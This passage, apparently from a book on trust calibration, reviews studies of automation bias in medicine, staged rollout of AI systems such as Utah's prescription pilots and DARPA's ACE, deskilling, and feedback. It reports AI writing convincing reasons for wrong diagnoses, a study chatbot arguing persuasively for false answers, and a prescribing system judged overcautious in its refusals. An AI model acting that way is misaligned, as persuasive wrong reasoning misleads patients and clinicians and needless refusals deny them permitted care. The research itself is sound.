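A warning about a program's weaknesses should tell users when to doubt the program. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 British lay people each rated 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. The AI gave a score for the chance of melanoma, a score for how familiar the image was, and a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

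The warning had a limited and inconsistent effect. People who saw it differed significantly from people who saw no examples or warnings in three of six analyses of how well their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and in four of six analyses of how well they estimated its accuracy. The warning had no reliable effect on overall trust in the system. Examples of confident and unconfident predictions made little difference. One likely reason for the warning's limited effect is that it described blurred images in general, so users still had to judge whether each image was blurred enough to matter.

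Trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, but participants never found out the right diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, while the warnings and examples they were given beforehand explained about 3%. The researchers concluded that the cases mattered more. Part of that difference is automatic, because someone who gave every prediction a trust rating of 70 would look well calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a harder set.

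### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Explanations should let people check the reasoning behind a recommendation and reject it if the reasoning is poor. This works only if users can recognise that the explanation for a bad recommendation is bad. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed how easily that can fail. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with an AI that was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and some also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model now several generations old. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

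| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Their average benefit was still the largest, at 7.7 points, because the AI was usually right. If these effects held for a less accurate AI, written explanations would become worse than the plain prediction once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

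GPT-4V wrote reasons for a diagnosis that a separate program had already made, so it could produce a plausible case for a wrong one. When that program mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, border and colour, which are all real warning signs. The similar images were also one-sided, because the system showed only images with the diagnosis it had predicted. By contrast, the similar-case accuracy in Behzad's experiment counted the AI's past errors. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

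Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. The AI's help raised the accuracy of their first choice from 11.5% to about 33%, and wrong advice had almost no measurable effect on it. The researchers credit the physicians' expertise, and medical students did defer more on the same task. But physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time give few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Each saw about 2.5 wrong recommendations, so if they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, the whole group had only about 44 initially correct answers on them.

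Other evidence suggests that biased AI can mislead clinicians too. In a 2023 study reported by Healthcare Dive, a systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) argues that common explanation methods don't give physicians a way to verify the prediction. A heat map can show that a program used the right part of a scan, but not whether it interpreted that part correctly.

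Xu's physicians improved least in accuracy with written explanations and most with a bare prediction, although the difference was not statistically significant. But written explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was .49 with written explanations and .08 without AI. An explanation may therefore help an expert judge when to seek more evidence even if it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

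### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who sees the AI's advice first may interpret the evidence to fit it. Committing to an answer beforehand should prevent this, and any disagreement with the AI then signals that the case needs another look. This approach can still fail, because people may drop a right answer as soon as they see the AI's wrong one. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports a skin-cancer experiment in which users decided before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 53% to 67%, but average accuracy fell on every case where the AI was wrong.

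Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision. Some participants decided alone and then saw the advice, while others saw it immediately and later reconsidered with it hidden. The researchers called people deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points on average, though this was not significant after adjusting for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, Xu describes this as a form of automation bias.

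However, the measure is crude, because a physician who ignored the AI but misdiagnosed the same cases would also count as deferential. The order made no measurable difference to final accuracy in either group, so the argument for deciding first depends more on preserving independent judgment than on any proven overall gain.

Deciding first also takes time, so it suits a doctor with one difficult diagnosis better than an analyst with four hundred photographs.

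The wider evidence is mixed. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five a negative one and six no explicit effect. The positive results came from measures such as getting a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice. Explanations based on examples or features of the case had no effect, nor did showing the AI's uncertainty. The negative results include conditions such as a difficult task or a poor impression of the AI, so they don't mean that five measures did harm. In most of the studies, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, so the results may not hold where advice appears immediately.

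AI advice can also suppress doubts that should lead someone to ask for help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice were less likely to withhold judgment and much more confident, although their accuracy fell by almost 18 percentage points. Adding stakes reduced the rise in confidence by less than a quarter and did not measurably change the declines in accuracy and in withholding judgment.

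Xu and colleagues suggest automatically requesting a second human opinion when the AI's advice significantly changes a person's initial assessment. For the doctor with 200 scans in the previous section, a colleague would review the 21 scans on which the doctor switched to the program's answer, including five where the doctor had been right at first. The colleague would not see the 24 scans on which the doctor wrongly rejected the program's advice.

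## Staged exposure of people and systems

After a hospital buys the cardiac program, its doctors still need time to gain experience with it. The hospital can choose what they see first and how much the program may do while they are learning. Staged exposure covers both choices. People begin with instruction, then practice on cases that include the system's failures, and then use the system live. The system begins with silent running, in which it works on live cases without showing its output to those who decide. It is then allowed to give advice, and later to take limited independent action.

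People and systems don't move through their stages together. A doctor who joins the hospital in the program's fifth year needs training, however good the program's record is, because they have never seen it make a mistake. And even a doctor with thirty years' experience can't vouch for a program that nobody has yet run on live patients.

### A ladder for people and a ladder for systems

Every rung needs an entry test, a limit on the harm that mistakes can do, and a condition for stepping back. Without a way back, authority can only grow. This is one possible ladder for doctors who use the invented cardiac program:

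| Doctor's stage | Entry test | Limit | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | None | No decisions | Not applicable |
| Practice on past cases | Doctor knows whom the program suits and how often it errs | Simulated decisions only | Doctor can't apply the instruction to cases |
| Practice with planted failures | Doctor accepts most right advice | Simulated decisions only | Doctor starts rejecting right advice wholesale |
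| Supervised live use | Doctor catches a set share of planted errors | A colleague confirms every discharge | Doctor follows seriously wrong advice |
| Independent live use | Doctor performs well over a set number of patients | Only the kinds of patient in the tests | Doctor fails a periodic retest, or the program changes |

The program needs its own ladder:

| Program's stage | Entry test | Limit | Step back if |
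|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Program is accurate on the hospital's past patients | Treating staff see no output | Accuracy drops on live patients |
| Advice | Program is accurate on live patients, including those under fifty | Doctor makes every decision | Doctors do worse with the program than without it |
| Action after approval | Doctors do better with the program than without it | Doctor approves each order | Doctors approve too many wrong orders |
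| Action with full review afterwards | Doctors rarely need to correct an order | Only harmless orders, such as a second blood test | The program causes serious harm or misses an emergency |
| Action with sampled review | Full review finds few errors, even on hard cases | Same orders and same kinds of patient | Errors in the sample pass a set rate, or the program changes |

The pass marks would depend on how bad each error is, as the thresholds for acting did in the cancer and missile examples. The program would never discharge patients on its own, because a patient who has a heart attack at home may not get back to the hospital in time.

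Silent running can establish how accurate the program is, but it can't show how doctors will respond to the program's advice, because they never see it. Moving from silent running to advice therefore requires a new test of doctor and program together. Silent running also leaves a record of real patients whom the program misjudged, and trainers can use those cases as planted failures on the doctors' ladder.

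### Meeting failures in training

Telling people that a system can fail is easier than letting them watch it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared the two approaches in a study of 24 people, who supervised a simulated life-support system with help from an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it might.

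The researchers measured complacency by how much of the information needed to verify a diagnosis each person checked before acting. This measure works even when the aid is right, so researchers don't have to wait for rare errors. People who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more of the information, but still not everything they should have. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who checked least.

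A second experiment found that people who experience one kind of failure become more watchful only for that kind. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, again trained 24 people, but this time the failures were misses, in which the aid raised no alarm. People who had experienced misses later watched the alarm function more closely and made fewer errors of omission. They were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses as people who had only heard a warning, and made no fewer errors of commission. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had become more specific, which is good calibration if only the alarm is faulty. Similarly, a radiologist who practises with software that overlooks tumours may still accept its false marks, so the practice cases have to include every kind of failure that matters.

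More checking doesn't always help, either. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examined how automation bias develops as people gain experience with an aid. A failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of reliable operation did. But some people who followed wrong advice had looked at the contradicting information and either discounted it or failed to take it in. Trainers who only record whether someone opened the right screen would miss this.

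These results conflict less than they seem to with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments found a reduction in some errors, well short of prevention. They were also small laboratory studies that tested people soon after training, so they can't establish how someone will behave a year later.

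### Twenty hours of instruction

Many hospitals would find a course easier to arrange than a simulator. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model now several generations old. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

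Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

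If the planted errors hurt performance only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered reasoning scores in those cases by about 28 points. Overreliance may not explain the whole drop, because the comparison group had good advice on the same cases, and even a physician who spotted every planted error would have lacked that help. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the drop came from following wrong advice and how much from not having good advice.

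Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't measure the course's effect. It does show that physicians still missed many errors after 20 hours of instruction. Half the cases contained a serious mistake, far more than most people would expect from a useful tool, and physicians who noticed one had good reason to look for others.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested help at the moment of decision. Its 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so trained physicians still had room to improve.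 The trial tested both cues together, but the case-by-case rating is more likely to be the cause, since overall accuracy had little effect on decisions in Behzad's experiment.

### How real schemes widen a system's authority

Medicine has well-developed methods for the early stages of exposure. Hospitals already use silent running, and Vasey and colleagues published a guideline in 2022, DECIDE-AI, for the first small studies in live care. Investigators who follow it report errors, changes made to the system during the study, how often users agreed with the system, and how users' performance changed as they learned. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline and sets no pass mark, so hospitals must still decide whether the results justify moving to the next stage.

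Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives companies temporary relief from state rules so that they can test AI in regulated work. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctronic's software can't change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. The office later set numerical targets for a second company, Legion Health. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a third, Nolla Health, which began issuing initial prescriptions for acne in September 2026.

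| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common medicines | Renewing some psychiatric medicines | First prescriptions for milder acne |
| Physician approves each one before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Daily, for 500 patients |
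| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Monthly | Weekly |
| Agreement with physicians needed to end prior approval | No figure in the safety protocol | Over 98% | At least 95% |

The 95% figure comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also require that a system like Nolla's miss none of its "hard stops", the conditions under which it must hand a patient to a person. Their first stage is stricter than the one in the table, with two independent physicians approving each prescription. Under these rules, a severe adverse event or critical failure pauses the system's independent action and returns every prescription to a physician.

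Doctronic's early results show how hard it is to choose a pass mark. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after seven months the system was still in its first stage. Over the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in about 6 of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed a prescription when the first physician wanted more information. In most of these cases, a second physician agreed with the system's recommendation. Reviewers thought the system was overcautious in 31% of the remaining 28% of cases, which it declined to renew.

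An agreement rate of 91% would miss Legion's 98% target. But *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree on only 91% of these renewals, Legion's target would require the program to agree with a physician more often than another physician does. The target may be more realistic for Legion's narrower list of medicines. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and a physician who sees the program's recommendation before forming a view may agree too readily. Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

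Measuring agreement on single renewals can also miss harm that builds up over time. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, partly because patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal could look reasonable to a reviewer while the patient went without a better drug. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The pilot agreement's cap on refills before the patient must see a clinician answers this worry better. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months, although outside testers who tried to abuse the system had found vulnerabilities. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and any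 extension required a new decision by the state.

### Pilots, trust and the X-62A

Test flying allows exposure to increase more gradually, because a safety pilot can take over before a mistake becomes a crash. Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used dogfighting to build and measure pilots' trust in AI (DARPA's *ACE*). The software handles the aircraft's manoeuvres so the pilot can choose strategy, targets and weapons. The developers moved from simulated F-16s to the X-62A, a modified F-16, in under three years, and the first flights took place in December 2022 (DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023)). In the later dogfights, safety pilots could disengage the AI but never had to, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine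 learning*.

The programme gave as much attention to staging the pilots' exposure as to staging the AI's. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes flights in a two-seat L-29 jet where sensors recorded pilots' physiological responses as clues to whether they trusted the AI. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, measured where pilots looked during live combat manoeuvres, along with their workload, performance and trust. The pilots did other combat tasks while a simulated autonomous agent appeared to fly the aircraft. When the researchers added a system designed to direct the pilots' attention, task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

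Higher trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before. A pilot's gaze shows how much the pilot checks the autopilot, but a pilot may look away out of confidence or because a missile warning has just sounded. To judge calibration, researchers would have to vary how well the AI flies and see whether pilots check more when it flies badly.

DARPA (2026) reports that an AI agent is now controlling a second type of modified F-16 in flight tests. The X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights using data from an infrared sensor (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that by September 2026, AI was routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and that combat beyond visual range was the next step.

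The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies the authority of AI in civil aviation in advance, using three levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works with a person as a team, and level 3 AI acts largely or wholly by itself. Each level divides in two. At level 2, the person either keeps full authority or shares some of it with the system. EASA's 2024 guidance covered levels 1 and 2, and in November 2025 the agency put its first regulatory proposal on AI out for consultation. The levels help a regulator decide how much evidence to demand. But they describe what designers intend a system to do, and a system does not move to level 2 because it has a good record at level 1. Someone other than EASA has to supply the tests for moving a system up a level.

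### Easy stages and hard ones

Moving a system to the next stage because of its record assumes that the next stage resembles the last. In a dogfight within visual range, a safety pilot can see the other aircraft and judge what the AI is doing. Beyond visual range, the pilot and the AI both depend on sensors, and a mistaken identification may look just like a correct one. If safety pilots never used the safety switch during dogfights, that is good evidence about how the AI handles dogfights, but much weaker evidence about whether a pilot would notice it intercepting the wrong aircraft.

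War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* argues for phasing AI in with an example that has a similar gap. A US Air Force wing plans to use machine learning first to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software, and eventually to adjust to enemy threats in near real time. Engineers will learn a great deal about the technology from the early work. But they will do that work on the ground, where they can check the results before anyone flies with them, and real-time use removes that protection.

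Utah's original rule also had this weakness. Doctronic could leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each medicine on its list. Even for a single drug, a few hundred error-free cases can't rule out a rare, serious error. The state now requires each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions before that group can advance, so easy renewals of blood-pressure tablets should no longer help the system qualify to renew blood thinners. It has also removed two drugs from the list.

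In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, however, the health law professor Michelle Mello warns of scope creep, in which approval of one use quickly leads to far more AI in health care than anyone first envisaged. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions within a year. But it put Nolla through separate stages instead of relying on Doctronic's record. That is the right response, because deciding whether to start a treatment is a different task from continuing one.

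Developers can also test a program in its next role before giving it that role. While the cardiac program advises on chest pain, it could draft orders for blood tests in the background, and doctors could compare the drafts with what they ordered themselves. This would test the program on the kind of patients it would serve in that role, but the doctors would still need a simulator to practise catching bad orders.

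### When nothing goes wrong for a long time

People have less reason to check a system with each stage it passes. If a program is wrong in one case in ten and a check takes five minutes, a doctor who checks every case spends 50 minutes checking for every error found. If the program is wrong in one case in a thousand, that rises to about 83 hours. Checking less often may be a sensible use of time, but it leaves the doctor unprepared when an error does occur.

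How well people monitor a system seems to depend on how steady its reliability is, as well as how high. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks in a flight simulation. People caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability alternated between high and low, but 33% when it stayed constant. Staged exposure is partly an attempt to produce steady reliability, so its success may encourage complacency.

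Removing other tasks won't necessarily prevent automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found it even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. When a system has a long record of good advice, people see no reason to check it, and they are even less likely to check when doing so is difficult.

One way to address this is to keep exposing people to failures after training ends. Airport X-ray software does this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags, then immediately telling the screener that they were fake. A hospital could plant wrong advice too, provided the program revealed the error before anyone acted on it. The hospital would need to choose the rate of planted errors carefully. If a program errs once in a thousand cases and the hospital plants an error in every fiftieth, nearly all the errors that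 doctors see will be fake. Doctors may stay alert but come to think the program is much less accurate than it is, and reject good advice. Telling them the true error rate would help, as would planting errors mainly in the kinds of cases where real ones would do the most harm.

### An update can undo earlier stages

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of treating a changed system as a familiar one. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* recounts how Boeing moved the engines on an existing airliner, which changed how it flew, and added software to make it handle like the older model. Boeing could then present the aircraft as an update and avoid the extensive retraining required for a new type. A bad sensor reading caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board, and regulators grounded the fleet for 20 months. Boeing and the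 regulator had relied on a different system's record, a mistake that carries over easily to AI, although this software was not AI.

AI makes such changes easy. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since reviewers had found many of its refusals overcautious. That may well be an improvement, but the extra renewals would come from cases that the cautious version had referred to a person. Physicians' 91% agreement with that version's recommendations is therefore not direct evidence about the extra renewals.

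Sending every updated program back to the first stage would be safe but slow, and it would discourage developers from fixing known faults. A more practical rule would send a program back only as far as the change warrants. Developers could rerun the updated program on stored cases, including every past failure, and compare its answers with the old version's. If the answers are identical, the program can stay at its current stage. If they differ, doctors should review the cases that changed, and the program should run on live patients of that kind without affecting their care before it is used to treat them. Doctors also have to learn what has changed, because the failures they practised on may no longer be the ones that matter.

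### Losing the skill to catch errors

Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that operators lose manual skills they rarely use but must still take over when automation fails. A doctor who reads every scan with AI could lose skills in the same way. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated control task, people who had used the most highly automated aid had trouble when they returned to manual control.

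The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

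The result fits a loss of skill, but other explanations are possible. The number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been busier, and their patients may have been different. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, which is also below the rate before AI was introduced. Either the loss of skill was so large that even the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else was lowering detection in both groups. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to flag something, which would be easier to reverse.

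Regular work without AI could reveal the decline and perhaps prevent it. A centre could reserve some days for unaided examinations, compare each doctor's detection rate with their earlier one, and return anyone whose rate had fallen to supervised practice. If the AI helps, though, patients examined on those days would lose some of the benefit. Practice on recorded examinations would avoid this, but it tests only whether a doctor can recognise a growth on a screen, not whether they can steer the camera to it.

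## Objective feedback and how much it can teach

A hospital has to find out which judgments were right, both to promote a program and to check that its doctors haven't lost their skills. Feedback on this is objective only if its source is independent of the system and its user. A laboratory result usually qualifies, but a doctor's feeling that the case went well doesn't, and neither does the opinion of a colleague who has just read the program's recommendation.

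Suppose the cardiac program recommends sending a patient home. If the patient is well a month later, the hospital has feedback on the outcome. If a second blood test shows heart damage, the hospital has feedback on whether the program was correct. If the hospital tells the doctor how many of the program's wrong recommendations the doctor followed last year, the doctor has feedback on their reliance on the program. These can differ, since a patient may do well after bad advice, and a doctor may know the program's error rate without knowing how many of its errors they catch.

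A hospital could use RAIR and RSR to give doctors feedback on their own reliance on AI. The doctor with 200 scans, who scored 0.40 on RAIR and 0.75 on RSR, would learn that rejecting correct advice was the larger problem. But reporting performance may not be enough to change behaviour. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users appreciated seeing performance comparisons, but their reliance did not improve significantly. It did improve when the AI asked them questions.

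### Learning with and without the right answer

People can learn quickly that an adviser is bad if someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot, which ran on the since-withdrawn GPT-4.5, argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot argued against the student's answer to a question they had been unsure about.

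Students adopted the chatbot's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had been wrong all four times. They had learned something from the feedback, but 61% is still well above the roughly 40% that the researchers expected from chance switching. Students could also trust a good record too much. When the previously reliable chatbot argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of the 24 students concerned. Feedback on past advice had taught them how much to trust the chatbot in general, but it had not helped them spot the chatbot's first mistake.

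A second experiment did not show participants the correct answers, and the chatbot's record then made no difference to how persuasive it was. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) suggests that people rely on agreement instead. Without feedback, participants' stated trust depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, not on how often the adviser was right. Agreement still had some effect when they got feedback. An analyst who never learns what the vehicles were may therefore come to trust a program that makes the same mistakes as the analyst.

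Feedback often seems not to change people's beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated its future accuracy. In 67.3% of trials, the estimate didn't change. On average, estimates changed by about half the amount a Bayesian calculation would give, but those that did change moved by about 95% of that amount. The 95% figure probably overstates how well people respond to feedback, because it excludes the cases where they didn't react.

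An unchanged estimate isn't proof that someone has ignored the evidence. In the Bayesian model that Biswas and colleagues used, a prior belief counts as a number of past cases, S. After c successes and f failures, a person who began with an estimate of p should believe

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Someone who starts at 80%, and gives that belief the weight of ten cases, should rise to 81.8% after one success and fall to 72.7% after one failure. Many people wouldn't bother to move a slider by 1.8 points. The formula shows why a run of expected successes teaches little, while one failure should matter more.

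### When experience teaches

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the right judgment, from wicked ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example of misleading feedback involves a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms appeared. The physician felt each patient's tongue with unwashed hands and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because he was spreading the disease himself. Since each case seemed to confirm his judgment, more practice would have made him more confident but no better at diagnosis.

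Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, later made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. A personnel manager who hires only people with high test scores never sees how low scorers would have performed. If the manager then gives the new recruits excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is. The test may also stop working when a different kind of person starts to apply. A larger sample reduces random error but may not correct any of these problems.

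Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with regular patterns, and prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, because sick infants show early signs and nurses soon find out which infants were infected. Experts on world politics have neither regular patterns to learn from nor prompt results, and their long-term forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

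One person can work in both kinds of environment. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among photo interpreters, poor performance among intelligence analysts, and both among physicians and nurses. The hypothetical analyst does both jobs, labelling vehicles in photographs and then forecasting where they will go next week. Confidence earned from labelling can easily carry over to the forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people are bad at noticing where their skill ends.

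The same conditions apply to learning when to doubt an AI. With prompt feedback, an analyst can learn that a program makes most of its errors over snow, but if the errors are random, the analyst can learn only how common they are.

### Physicians who had the evidence in front of them

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute gave physicians prompt and accurate results that contradicted an AI, and most of the physicians still followed the AI. The participants were recruited online, and the two experiments had 105 and 118 of them after exclusions. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug of unproven effectiveness. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician saw each patient's label before deciding, and learned immediately afterwards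 whether the patient had recovered.

The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The researchers recorded how often physicians gave the drug to each group, then asked the physicians to rate its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug: 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

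| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Effect size (d) | Correct rating for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | 0.91 | – |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 0.70 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | 0.95 | – |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0.69 | 0 |

The effect size d is the average gap between the two labels divided by how much that gap varied across physicians. By the usual conventions, the effects on treatment are large and the effects on the ratings are medium to large. Physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 after seeing all 60 results. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions.

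The physicians' own choices skewed what they saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 patients labelled high-sensitivity and 11 labelled low-sensitivity. At a 70% recovery rate, about 16 of the first group and 8 of the second would recover after treatment. Anyone who remembered successes instead of working out rates would conclude that the drug worked better in the first group. Consistent with this, physicians who treated more patients labelled low-sensitivity tended to rate the drug higher for them, with a correlation of .57.

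The physicians also seem to have overlooked the results of the patients they didn't treat. The drug was quite effective in the first experiment and useless in the second, only because the number of people who recovered without it had changed. Yet the average ratings fell by only two to four points. The high-sensitivity group's rating of about 68 or 70 is suspiciously close to 70%, the share of treated patients who recovered. Different physicians took part in each experiment, so this comparison is informal, but it suggests that many of them answered an easier question, how often treated patients recovered, instead of how effective the drug was.

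The physicians in the first experiment reasoned less badly than it may seem. The average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With numbers that small, even a perfect count couldn't have ruled out a real difference of 20 points in recovery, so giving the label some weight would have been reasonable. The reasoning in the second experiment is harder to defend. A physician who compared all treated patients with all untreated ones would nearly always have estimated the drug's benefit at within about 23 points of zero, far from the ratings physicians gave.

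Vinas and colleagues offer a partial defence. Medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told the participants whether the AI was validated or experimental. The disease was invented, so they couldn't draw on clinical knowledge, and they had no patient histories to consult. Physicians might do better with a familiar disease, or they might do worse, because results on a real ward rarely arrive at once and patients differ in much more than a label.

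Immediate feedback wasn't enough because it showed only each patient's outcome. The physicians had to work out what the outcomes implied about the AI, whereas Jones's students were told the right answer. A hospital could help its doctors with this by displaying recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under each label. Vinas and colleagues didn't test such a display, but it would remove the need to remember 60 results.

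### What a clean record proves

Suppose a doctor has followed the cardiac program for 50 patients and every recommendation has been right. If the program fails with probability p and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

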